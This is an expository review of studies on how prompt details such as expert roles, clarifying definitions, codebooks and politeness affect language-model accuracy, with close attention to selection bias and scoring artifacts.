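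Relevant details helped, as expected, but only slightly. Each step up in education added 0.7 points on average, each step towards the task's field added 0.2, and each step in specialization added 0.8. On most tasks, experts from the right and wrong fields scored about the same.

Adding irrelevant details such as "Your name is..." or "Your favorite color is..." lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. The worst name or color changed accuracy significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and usually lowered it. Taking the lowest of twelve scores exaggerates the harm, since one of twelve harmless names will score badly by chance. But a regression over all models and tasks also showed a significant drop, so chance doesn't seem to explain all of it. Some of the largest drops may be due to a change in the form of the replies, because the researchers extracted answers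 with text patterns.

They tried to fix this by telling the model to ignore irrelevant details, having it answer first without a role and then revise, and doing both. These measures helped models with 70 billion parameters or more and hurt smaller ones. Leaving out the name is easier for a user who only wants correct answers.

### The 44-point gain

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for roles. Their prompt tells the model that it is an expert in some profession and should use that expertise "to think step-by-step before answering". They compared it with the bare question and with the question followed by "Let's think step by step", using 20 models and seven benchmarks. By their count, the role prompt beat the better of the two baselines in about two-thirds of cases. The largest gain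 was on AQuA-RAT, a set of 254 algebra problems with five options each, where the accuracy of Google's Gemma3-12b rose from 23.2% to 67.3%.

The test combined eight roles, from mathematician to literacy specialist, with three positions for the role sentence (before the question, after it, or split around it), giving 24 variants. Three small OpenAI models ran all 24. Each open model ran about six, using the two roles it had picked most often when asked 100 times. In a second version of the test, each model named its own role. The main results show only the best variant for each model and benchmark.

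Reporting the best of many variants produces a gain even when no variant has any effect. The size of that gain can be estimated from the number of questions $n$ and the share $d$ of discordant questions between two variants. Suppose that all variants are equally good and that $d$ is 20% for any two of them. Each discordant question is then like a coin toss, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Each score contributes half of the variance, so a single score varies around the shared average by

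$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20}{2 \times 254}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

The highest of 24 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the best of 24 useless variants would therefore seem to beat an equally good baseline by about 4 points (1.95 × 2.0).

Comparing with the better of two baselines is somewhat fairer, because the baseline is then also chosen for its score. This lowers the expected gain from selection to about 2.8 points with 24 variants and 1.4 with six. The 20% is an assumption, and three placements of the same role probably agree more than this, which would lower the figures further. But the median gain over the better baseline on AQuA-RAT, across the 20 models, was only 2.2 points, and selection could account for most of it.

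The study's appendix lists every variant, so it's possible to undo the selection for the three models tested on all 24. These are their AQuA-RAT scores.

| Model | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | Average of 24 role variants | Best role variant | Variants above both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 86.2 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76.0 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 78.0 | 1 |
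| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 69.3 | 73.4 | 78.7 | 20 |

In the main results, all three models gain from roles, but on average a role lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by 9 points compared with the bare question. The only variant that improved its accuracy told the model it was a physician.

With GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, 20 of the 24 variants beat both baselines, which selection can't explain. Expertise doesn't explain it either. On these algebra problems, "mathematician" scored lowest of the eight roles and "literacy specialist" highest. "Politician", which the researchers tried as a deliberately unsuitable role, scored 79.5%, higher than any of the eight. Something in the role prompt helped this model, and it may have been the instruction to use one's knowledge and think before answering. The study didn't test that instruction without a profession.

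### Could the scoring explain it?

Selection also can't explain Gemma3-12b's 44-point gain. All six variants with roles from the list scored between 48% and 67%, far above baselines of 21% and 23%. Those baselines are strangely low, since random guessing among five options would score 20% and the same model solved 86% of the word problems in GSM8K without a role. It also solved 86% of the algebra problems in the harder MATH benchmark, where the researchers told models what form the answer should take.

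On AQuA-RAT they gave no such instruction. Their program looked for the first piece of text that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. They also mention scanning the reply in reverse when it has no phrase like "The answer is", so the exact order is unclear. If the program scanned from the start, a reply that begins "A merchant buys..." may have been scored as option A. If it read the same letter nearly every time, the score would be about 20% no matter how good the algebra was.

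Other results in the appendix support the same conclusion. When Gemma3-12b chose its own role, "mathematics educator", it scored 58.7% with the role sentence after the question. With the sentence split around the question, it scored 23.2%, exactly the same as the step-by-step baseline. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 85% to 33% when "Let's think step by step" followed the question. GPT-4o, in the role of a mathematician, got 94% on the middle-school part of a reading test and 7% on the high-school part, where guessing would give about 25%. None of these changes is likely to reflect what the models could do. More likely, the program misread the replies, or in the last case a run broke off early.

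So the 44-point gain probably comes mostly from more answers being in a form the scorer could read. That would fit with what Hua and colleagues found, which is that strict scoring can create swings of this size. Rescoring the saved replies with a second model would settle the question.

The MATH results are a useful check because the models could produce the required format. Khan and colleagues say their method "consistently outperforms" the baselines on MATH. On the algebra problems, the best role variant beat the better baseline by an average of 0.6 points across the 20 models, but picking the best variant could by itself produce a gain that large. With GPT-4.1, the best role variant scored below the better baseline in four of the seven topics. Gemma3-12b gained 11 points in intermediate algebra and lost 7 in number theory.

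The researchers ran no paired significance tests, which compare two prompts question by question, and they advise caution about small gains. They also cite a 2024 study by Han and Wang in which the role of a "helpful mathematician", combined with step-by-step reasoning, did not improve results and sometimes worsened them.

### Roles that lower accuracy

There is stronger evidence that an unsuitable role lowers accuracy than that a suitable one raises it, although some of the numbers are just as doubtful. Khan and colleagues told six models that they were expert poets, comedians or politicians. The models scored lower than they did with the best ordinary role in 51 of 54 comparisons. Gemma2-9b got only 3.9% on AQuA-RAT when told it was a poet. This is far below what guessing would get, so the scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in its output.

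The results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without lettered options, are more believable. All 18 scores fell, by a median of 4.8 points. Part of the fall is because the ordinary role had been picked for its high score, so almost any replacement would look worse. But four of the 18 scores fell by 10 points or more, which is too much to be explained by how the ordinary role was picked.

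The same problem affects the study's test of the word "expert". Replacing it with "amateur" lowered the score in all 18 comparisons, which the researchers take as evidence that cues of expertise matter. But replacing it with "top", which means nearly the same as "expert", also lowered the score in 16 of 18. Comparing "amateur" with "top" is fairer, because neither word had been selected for doing well. "Amateur" scored lower than "top" in all 18 comparisons, but by a median of only about one point.

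Luz de Araujo and Roth found that average MMLU scores rose with each level of schooling assigned to the role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found this order in more than half of the tasks for the largest Llama and Gemma models, but in few tasks for the smaller ones or for Qwen. A role that implies limited knowledge seems to keep a model from using some of what it has learned, but calling a model an expert can't supply knowledge that it lacks.

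These results suggest that a role used for a reason other than accuracy, such as setting the style of replies, should not imply ignorance of the subject or include irrelevant details.

### Where to put the role

Khan and colleagues found no position that worked best everywhere. Averaging over all eight roles avoids the selection problem and shows how much the position can matter. These three cases show the range. RACE-h is the high-school reading test.

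| Model and benchmark | Before the question | After the question | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, OpenBookQA | 83.4 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, AQuA-RAT | 69.8 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, RACE-h | 79.3 | 82.1 | 82.1 |

For all eight roles, "before" scored higher than "after" in the first row and lower in the last. In both rows, moving the sentence changed the average more than most changes of profession did. Because the sentence also contains the instruction to think step by step, the effect may have little to do with roles. In the first two rows, the program's trouble with reading letters could also contribute.

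Less is known about whether a persona works better in the system message or the user message. Rouzegar and Makrehchi moved a task instruction, with no persona in it, from one to the other. Across 16 zero-shot comparisons, the change in correctness score ranged from −1 to +4 points and averaged about +1. Ferrazzo kept the role in the system message and strengthened it by telling GPT-4o-mini, in its role as a native French speaker in a language study, to concentrate and answer attentively. The model's accuracy at spotting newly coined words stayed at about 98%, while its accuracy on sentences without such words rose from 77% to 83%. Neither study compared the same persona in the two positions, so neither shows which is better.

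### Models trained to reason

All of this evidence comes from models that answer directly or reason when prompted to. Khan and colleagues suggest that roles remain useful as a cheap alternative to models trained to reason, but they tested no such models and describe the effect of roles on them as unexplored. The newest OpenAI model in their study, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025.

A model trained to reason already works through a problem before answering, so the "think step-by-step" half of the role prompt should help it little. The effect of the assigned role is harder to predict. The model might ignore an irrelevant role, or it might reason in character and imitate an "amateur's" limits throughout a much longer chain of steps. A useful test would run the same questions with no role, an expert role and an amateur role, and report the results for every variant.

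## When do clarifying statements help?

A clarifying statement can raise accuracy if the model would otherwise answer a different question from the one being scored. If the model already understands the task, there is no misunderstanding for the statement to correct. Controlled comparisons are mostly consistent with this, but in several, a sensible-looking definition lowered accuracy.

### Kinds of clarification

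Suppose a parcel company wants a model to label customer emails "complaint" or "question", and one customer writes, "Why hasn't my parcel arrived?" The company could add any of these sentences to its prompt.

| Kind | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a label | "An email that reports a problem is a complaint, even if it ends in a question mark." | The label for this email |
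| Resolution of an ambiguity | "Label the customer's latest email, not the whole thread." | Which text the model labels |
| Background | "We promise delivery within one day." | Whether a two-day wait counts as a problem |
| Output format | "Reply with one word." | Whether a program can extract the answer |
| Restatement | "Your task is to decide whether the email is a complaint or a question." | Nothing about the task |
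| Exhortation | "Be careful." | Nothing about the task |

The first three kinds can change how the model understands the task. A format instruction mainly affects the scoring, though its effect can be large enough to matter, as in the Wharton School test covered in the next section. A restatement or an exhortation gives a careful reader no reason to answer differently. (Ferrazzo did see a gain after telling a model to concentrate, but that instruction was part of a strengthened role.)

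Whether a clarifying statement resolves an ambiguity also depends on the rest of the prompt. "Largest means largest by area" clarifies "Which country is the largest?" but only restates "Which country has the largest area?"

### A simple model of misreading

Say that a model misreads an item when it answers under an interpretation that the key doesn't use. Let $m$ be the share of items it misreads, $a$ its accuracy on the items it reads correctly, and $b$ its accuracy on the ones it misreads. The last number is usually above zero, because two interpretations often lead to the same answer. Overall accuracy is then

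$$A = (1-m)\,a + m\,b .$$

Suppose a model misreads 30% of items, and gets 90% right when it reads them correctly and 40% right when it doesn't. Its accuracy is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. A clarification that cuts misreading to 10% raises accuracy to 85%. A restatement doesn't reduce misreading, so accuracy stays at 75%.

If misreading falls from $m_0$ to $m_1$, accuracy rises by $(m_0-m_1)(a-b)$. A clarification can therefore reduce misreading and still add little accuracy. For example, on hard questions that the language model gets right only 45% of the time when it reads them correctly, cutting misreading from 30% to 10% adds one percentage point. Experiments normally report only $A$, so the formula is better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

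Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give a more general account of the same idea. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the possible answers given only the prompt, and $p_z$ the probabilities once we also know that the user meant $z$. If we measure uncertainty by entropy, $H$, it splits into two parts:

$$H(p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[H(p_z)]}_{\text{remains after clarification}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[D_{KL}(p_z \,\|\, p)]}_{\text{expected gain from clarification}}$$

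The last term measures how far the answer probabilities move, on average, when we learn what the user meant. Suppose half the people who ask for the largest country mean area and half mean population. The answer is then equally likely to be Russia or India, so there is one bit of uncertainty, and clarification removes it. "Will this coin land heads?" also has one bit of uncertainty, but no clarification can reduce it. If the prompt already fixes what the user means, this term is zero.

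The full decomposition has a third term for the model's own errors, which better training, but not clarification, can reduce. The expected gain from clarification is never negative because it assumes an ideal predictor that learns the user's true meaning. In practice, a clarifying statement may give the wrong meaning, or the model may misuse a correct statement.

### Definitions fitted to the data

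*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether definitions help. RVL-CDIP is a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. It has 16 categories, such as letter, memo, budget and invoice, but its creators never published definitions of them. Some of the contents are hard to guess from the names. "Budget" includes checks and requests for campaign contributions, "presentation" includes press releases, and "resume" includes business cards.

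Larson and Leach gave four models the text of each page and one of three prompts. The first prompt listed only the category names. The second added definitions fitted to the collection, including the surprising contents. The third instead added general dictionary definitions of similar length. All three used the same role ("You are a document categorization system") and the same output format, so only the descriptions differed. The models classified 38,377 test pages from the collection and 1,001 pages from other sources. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

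| Model | Pages | Names only | Fitted definitions | Dictionary definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | RVL-CDIP | 67.6 | 73.8 | 67.8 |
| | Other sources | 87.8 | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | RVL-CDIP | 64.6 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| | Other sources | 84.3 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | RVL-CDIP | 62.3 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
| | Other sources | 85.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| Mistral 7B | RVL-CDIP | 57.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
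| | Other sources | 78.2 | 76.4 | 68.3 |

On the collection itself, fitted definitions added about 6 points for Maverick and gpt-oss-20b. Dictionary definitions added less than 0.2 points, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.45. The improvement therefore came from information about how this collection had been sorted, which no dictionary contains, and not from a longer prompt or from having definitions of some kind. Larson and Leach had to settle some of these sorting conventions by counting. For example, they assigned checks to "budget" because checks made up 8.8% of the budget pages they reviewed and only 3.8% of the invoices.

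The dictionary definitions still changed many individual answers. With Maverick, 1,207 pages went from wrong to right and 1,147 from right to wrong. These changes affected about 6% of the pages but nearly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved.

If the fitted definitions work by describing one collection's conventions, they should help less on other documents. They did help less for the three models that had gained from them. Maverick's advantage shrank to half a point, and the other two did worse than with bare names, one slightly and one clearly. Only Qwen's loss of 3.8 points was statistically significant by itself, with 49 pages going from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right.

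About 10.5% of the collection's labels are wrong by the audit's own criteria, so the fitted definitions might have helped the models reproduce mistakes. This seems unlikely to be the main reason for the gain. Measured against corrected labels, Maverick gained 7.1 points from the fitted definitions, compared with 6.2 against the original ones. (The same researchers wrote the definitions and the criteria for correction, so we would expect the two to agree to some extent.)

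Mistral, the smallest of the four models, did best with bare names on both sets of pages. Fitted definitions lowered its score on the collection by 2.4 points. Problems with the output format don't explain this loss, which grew to 2.9 points when Larson and Leach left out every page on which any prompt had produced an unreadable reply.

In a further test, the models classified 2,909 documents that belonged to none of the sixteen categories, with "none of the above" as a seventeenth option. Given only the category names, gpt-oss-20b rejected 37% of the documents. It rejected 52% with fitted definitions and 59% with dictionary definitions, although these definitions had barely improved its accuracy. All four models rejected the most documents with dictionary definitions. The test didn't measure how often the models would reject documents that did belong to a category, so a higher rejection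 rate may not be an improvement.

### How much detail a codebook needs

Researchers who study text often write a *codebook*, a set of instructions for the people who label the text. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used three codebooks from experimental economics as prompts and varied how much of each they included.

One task was to tell promises from empty talk in 1,494 messages by players of a public goods game, in which people decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The other two were to judge how strategically a player was thinking, in 493 messages from a voting game and 851 from coordination games. Both tasks use a scale from economics called level-k, in which a level-1 player responds to opponents who don't think strategically, a level-2 player responds to level-1 opponents, and so on. The answer key contained only items on which two human annotators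 agreed.

The researchers divided each codebook into definitions of the categories, a description of the experiment and, for the level-k tasks, the theory. They included the definitions either in full or as a single sentence. They included the description and the theory each in full, at one of two shorter lengths, or not at all. Combining these options in every possible way gave 8 prompts for the promise task and 32 for each level-k task. Across all the experiments in the study, the four models handled about 703,000 requests.

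This table compares a one-sentence definition with the full codebook, both without worked examples. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Promises, short | Promises, full | Voting, short | Voting, full | Coordination, short | Coordination, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 47.4 | 81.3 | 49.6 | 81.0 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 | 64.3 | 52.5 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 | 66.2 | 50.1 | 83.0 | 43.6 | 74.6 |
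| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 | 63.3 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 38.8 | 64.4 |

The full codebook raised accuracy on the level-k tasks by 16 to 34 points but made little difference to the promise task. The misreading model would predict this contrast if a language model interprets "promise" correctly without the codebook but needs more than one sentence to interpret "level 2" in a particular game.

That explanation, which the researchers also give, can't be complete. When they added the codebook's 21 worked examples to the short prompt for promises, GPT 5.4's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.8%. So the model did apply a different standard for promises than the annotators, and the examples conveyed the difference while the written definitions, though long, didn't.

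Background information partly made up for missing definitions. In the voting task, when the prompt gave only a one-sentence definition, adding the theory raised accuracy. Adding a description of the experiment hurt accuracy or barely helped unless the prompt also included the theory. With full definitions, the two larger models gained little from either kind of background, and the two smaller ones did best with little or no description of the experiment.

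The paper's headline result of 82–88% agreement with human annotators applies only to GPT 5.4, using prompts that also contained worked examples. The other three models scored between 68% and 87% with the same prompts.

### What made no difference

Çelebi and Penczynski also tested changes that added no information about the categories, such as replacing headings and bullet points with plain text or prose. Accuracy changed significantly in only 2 of 48 comparisons with the full codebook, and in 12 of 48 with the short prompt. Those 12 included both gains and losses, and half came from the smallest model.

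Assigning a role alone, such as a behavioral economist with expertise in level-k reasoning, never had a significant effect on any model when the prompt included the full codebook. A sentence that named the kind of experiment, without a role, raised GPT 5.4's accuracy slightly, by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 on the coordination games. Earlier tests of expert roles did not compare a role with a plain hint about the topic.

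GPT 5.4's performance also did not change significantly when the researchers lengthened the codebook by 50% to 275%, whether with relevant explanation or irrelevant text. The added text did affect the smaller models' performance when they were given no worked examples. Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point for every model. For GPT 5.4, the unedited codebook, with its notes on payment and software, worked about as well as the cleaned version.

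Reasoning was no substitute for missing definitions, because a model can't work out by thinking alone which convention a group of annotators followed. With a one-sentence definition, reasoning raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 19.7 points on the coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 points on the voting game. With the full codebook, reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 points on any task.

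These are favorable conditions for a codebook because the researchers had designed the experiments, the messages were about narrow topics, and the categories came from a formal theory. Codebooks for political speeches or social media posts often have short, overlapping definitions, so adding explanation may help more there.

### Ambiguous questions and incomplete tasks

In 2023, Deng and co-authors proposed having the model itself clarify the question. Their prompt asked it to rephrase and expand the question, then respond. One task was to say whether a famous person was born in an even month, which could mean an even-numbered month or one with an even number of days. They reported higher accuracy on a range of questions.

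A rewrite of this kind adds nothing about the user's meaning that wasn't already in the prompt, so by the reasoning of Vashurin and colleagues, it would be useless to an ideal predictor. It can still help an actual model that has the relevant information but would otherwise start answering before settling on an interpretation. If the prompt is ambiguous, the rewrite commits the model to a guess that only the user can check.

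A small experiment in *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared requests that lacked such information with two ways of supplying it. The original requests included "Plan a vacation in Europe" and "Generate code for user input." One alternative used a checklist covering the model's role or rules, the context and the answer format. In the other, ChatGPT, Claude or Grok first asked one to three questions. On a scale from 0 to 8, the original requests averaged 5.67, the versions with questions 6.67 and the checklist versions 7.50.

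The gain was largest for the coding task, where the checklist raised the score from 4.67 to 7.83. That is unsurprising, since "Generate code for user input" doesn't name a programming language. The study can't show which part of the checklist helped, because the role, the context and the format always appeared together. The people who ran the prompts also scored the replies, presumably knowing which prompt had produced each one.

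Larger studies have tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses*, the programs that manage an agent's context and run its tools. This gave 20,160 runs. An evaluator checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the original constraints. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed each check.

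| Missing information | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The table shows that stating the goal or the context lets the agent finish, while stating the constraints keeps it from doing something forbidden along the way. An agent without the constraints finishes just as often, so a user who checks only the result wouldn't notice that it had broken them. Ambiguous information did less damage than missing information, and 25% to 34% of the runs with ambiguous information passed both checks.

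The effects are larger than a single sentence would normally produce. The researchers also changed tool descriptions and replies, and deliberately provided tools that broke the constraints. A careful person who had never heard of a rule would often have broken it too.

The agents received no reply when they asked for clarification, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a reply. They replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. This raised the share of runs passing both checks from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, largely because agents seldom asked about rules they had not been told about. The estimates assume that the user's reply would have restored everything that was missing.

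In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed what happened after agents received a reply. They deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user, who knew what was missing. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original task in at least one of three attempts. With one piece missing, it solved 60.5% without the tool and 73.7% with it. With two pieces missing, it solved 38.7% without the tool and 80.6% with it.

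The drops overstate how much a typical sentence matters, since the researchers chose half of these test versions because agents had always failed on them in trials. The recovery after a question is more informative. Supplying the missing information during the task made success possible again, which shows that its absence caused many of the failures.

### When clarification lowers accuracy

In the misreading model, a clarification lowers accuracy if it increases misreading, most directly by defining a label differently from the answer key. This is probably why Qwen lost accuracy on documents from other sources, because the fitted definitions described conventions that those documents didn't follow.

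Even the fitted definitions don't fully match the criteria in the same audit. The prompt defines invoices as including "quotations, and estimates", while the published criteria put quotes and estimates under "budget". A model that followed the prompt could therefore get an estimate wrong when scored against the corrected labels. Larson and Leach don't report how often this happened, but the boundary is clearly difficult, since 1,846 of the 2,129 invoice pages that they moved to another category became budgets.

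A definition can also be correct in general but too narrow for the task. The dictionary prompt defines a budget as an estimate of *future* income and expenses, which excludes reports of past spending. It defines a scientific publication as a periodical, although most of the pages in that category are articles. This may partly explain why dictionary definitions lowered Qwen's accuracy on the collection by 3.7 points and Mistral's accuracy on other documents by 9.9 points. The audit doesn't break these losses down by category, so the cause is uncertain.

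Clarifying statements can lower a strong model's accuracy too. When GPT 5.4 reasoned before classifying promises, it got 82.7% right with a one-sentence definition and 73.0% with the full definitions and description. Çelebi and Penczynski don't explain the drop, but reasoning may have led the model to apply the written rules more literally than the annotators did.

Extra text can also make a model less accurate on items it already reads correctly. In the toy model, suppose a long, useless explanation leaves misreading at 30% but lowers accuracy on correctly read items from 90% to 85%. Overall accuracy then falls from 75% to 71.5%. The risk seems greatest for small models, but long sets of rules can also hurt newer ones, as a later section describes.

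Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption. When the detail was removed altogether, an agent could sometimes notice the gap and ask. An ambiguous clarifying statement may therefore be worse than none.

### How to test a proposed sentence

The following test can show whether a sentence removes a real ambiguity. It needs some items with known answers.

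1. Write down two interpretations that a careful person might hold after reading the prompt without the sentence. If there is only one, the sentence is a restatement or an exhortation.
2. Mark the items on which the two interpretations lead to different answers. If there are none, the sentence may be true and relevant, but it can't raise accuracy by resolving this ambiguity.
3. Check which interpretation the answer key follows on those items, and make sure that the sentence states the same one.
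4. Run the model on new items with the sentence, without it, and with a restatement of similar length. See whether the improvements occur on the items where the interpretations differ.

For example, the parcel company might find that the correct labels for 40 of 200 emails depend on whether a question can count as a complaint. Resolving this ambiguity can change accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. Suppose the new definition corrects 16 of these 40 labels and introduces 2 errors, while among the other 160 it corrects 3 and introduces 3. Accuracy rises by 7 points, all from the ambiguous emails. If most of the corrections had been among the other 160, the company should look for another cause, such as a change in the format of the model's replies.

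As a quicker check, Çelebi and Penczynski suggest rewording or reformatting the prompt to see if the results change. They argue that a prompt with enough information should give stable results. A change in results is a useful warning that the prompt may be unclear, but stable results are only weak evidence that it is clear. GPT 5.4 got about half of the level-k items wrong with the short prompt, yet only 3 of 12 formatting changes significantly affected its accuracy across the three tasks.

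The second step can also be automated. Vashurin and colleagues had models generate possible clarifications of a question and measured how much the answers depended on them. On 1,000 pairs of questions, each with one version missing some information, this measure ranked the damaged question above an undamaged one 77% to 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ordinary uncertainty about the answer did almost as well, at 74% to 77%. On real questions that people had marked as ambiguous or clear, the new measure reached only 60% to 67%, while ordinary uncertainty was no better than chance. The new measure is therefore too unreliable to replace a person who knows the task.

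For classification tasks, the model's errors can show which definitions need work. In *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization*, Rehmat, Saeed and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite category definitions after seeing examples from the categories that a classifier confused most often. They report consistent improvements on news articles and web pages, and used separate pages for the final test. Their classifiers compared numerical representations of pages and definitions instead of following a prompt, so the method may work differently with a chat model. Definitions fitted in this way may also work poorly on documents from a new source, as they did in the RVL-CDIP audit.

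In that audit's prompts, the entry "checks and check stubs" under "budget" passes the test for a useful definition, because a careful reader could have filed a check under "invoice" and the collection contains many checks. The dictionary prompt's definition of an email as "a message sent by email" fails at the first step.

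## Does politeness or rudeness change accuracy?

Ordinary courtesy, such as "please" or "would you be so kind", has little or no consistent effect on how many questions a model answers correctly. Insults, threats and lavish flattery have lowered accuracy a lot in a few models and hardly at all in others. The widely reported finding that rudeness makes ChatGPT more accurate is based on a difference of two questions out of 50, and the difference disappeared when the same researchers repeated the test.

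### Eight levels of politeness

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote one prompt for each of eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. The rudest English prompt called the model a scumbag. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 5,700 English questions from MMLU.

| Politeness level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
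|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (politest) | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| 7 | 58.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 78.6 | 52.2 |
| 5 | 58.1 | 78.2 | 50.8 |
| 4 | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 |

With the rudest prompt, Llama-2 scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals may explain much of this low score. In a separate test of social bias, the model tended to refuse when given the rudest prompt, and refusing an exam question would count as a wrong answer. The base version of Llama-2, without instruction tuning, lost only 3 points between the second-rudest prompt and the rudest.

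GPT-3.5's scores stay within 3 points of each other if the lowest politeness level is excluded. GPT-4 scored highest at level 4 and lowest at the adjacent level 3, and it scored slightly higher with the rudest prompt than with the politest. Each level had only one wording, so a gap between neighboring levels may come from something in the wording other than politeness. Llama-2, however, tended to score higher with politer prompts, by up to 6 points.

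The scoring may have favored polite prompts a little. A reply counted as correct if the right choice appeared anywhere in it, so a long reply that mentioned several options was more likely to be marked correct. When Yin and colleagues asked for summaries, the models generally wrote more for polite prompts than for moderately impolite ones. If they did the same on the exam questions, some of the advantage of polite prompts came from longer replies.

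The other languages showed different patterns. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest at level 2, the second-rudest, and 7 points lower at level 1, the rudest. In Chinese, its two lowest scores came from the rudest and the politest prompts. Yin and colleagues conclude that impolite prompts often hurt performance and that excessive politeness doesn't reliably help. The evidence that impoliteness hurts comes largely from the insult at level 1.

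### "Please" against "I order you"

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared milder wordings by testing GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Two others used "What is the correct answer to this question", one with an instruction to reply in the form "The correct answer is..." and one without.

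The researchers asked every question 100 times under each prompt. They used three standards for counting a question as passed: at least 51 correct answers, at least 90, or all 100. The table shows the percentage of questions a model passed with one prompt minus the percentage it passed with another.

| Comparison | Model | At least 51 | At least 90 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" minus "I order you" | GPT-4o | −4.0 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
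| | GPT-4o-mini | +6.6 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| With format instruction minus without | GPT-4o | +1.5 | +5.6 | +8.6 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | −1.5 | +10.1 | +12.1 |

Only one of the six differences between "Please" and "I order you" was statistically significant, the 6.6-point advantage of "Please" for GPT-4o-mini at the lowest standard (p = 0.006). GPT-4o scored higher with "I order you" at the same standard, though not significantly. The GPT-4o-mini result would remain significant after a correction for six comparisons, but not after a correction for all 36 prompt comparisons the report lists.

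On single questions the two wordings could produce very different results. GPT-4o got one question right 61 points more often after "Please", and another 63 points more often after "I order you". With 100 repetitions per wording, chance gives such a difference a standard deviation of at most 7 points, so these gaps are real even though they are the largest of 198. But they nearly cancel out over the whole set. The test also had no paraphrase control, so we can't tell whether politeness caused the swings or whether any change of opening words would have done the same. (A later section discusses why single questions can swing like this.)

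The format instruction had a larger effect, but only at the stricter standards. It barely changed how many questions the models usually got right. A few replies that the scoring program can't read are enough to make a model fail the strictest standard on a question, because 97 correct answers out of 100 meet only the two lower standards. The instruction may therefore have made the models more consistent, or only made their replies easier to score.

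It is also unclear which prompts contained the formatting instruction. The polite and commanding prompts scored about the same as the prompt without it, and well below the prompt with it at the strictest standard. But the researchers' web summary, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), shows the instruction under all four prompts, including the one defined as lacking it. The "Please" and "I order you" prompts seem to have been treated the same way, so comparing them with each other is fair. Comparing either with the formatted baseline is risky, because the effect of a missing formatting instruction could be mistaken for an effect of tone.

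### Two questions in fifty

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), of Pennsylvania State University, reported in *Mind Your Tone* that GPT-4o became steadily more accurate as prompts became ruder. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, with an answer key, and put different openings before each question. A very polite opening was "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a very rude one was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no opening. Quiroz-Gutierrez covered the result for *Fortune* in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*.

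The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, in the original test and in the researchers' repeat of February 2026.

| Tone | 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 |

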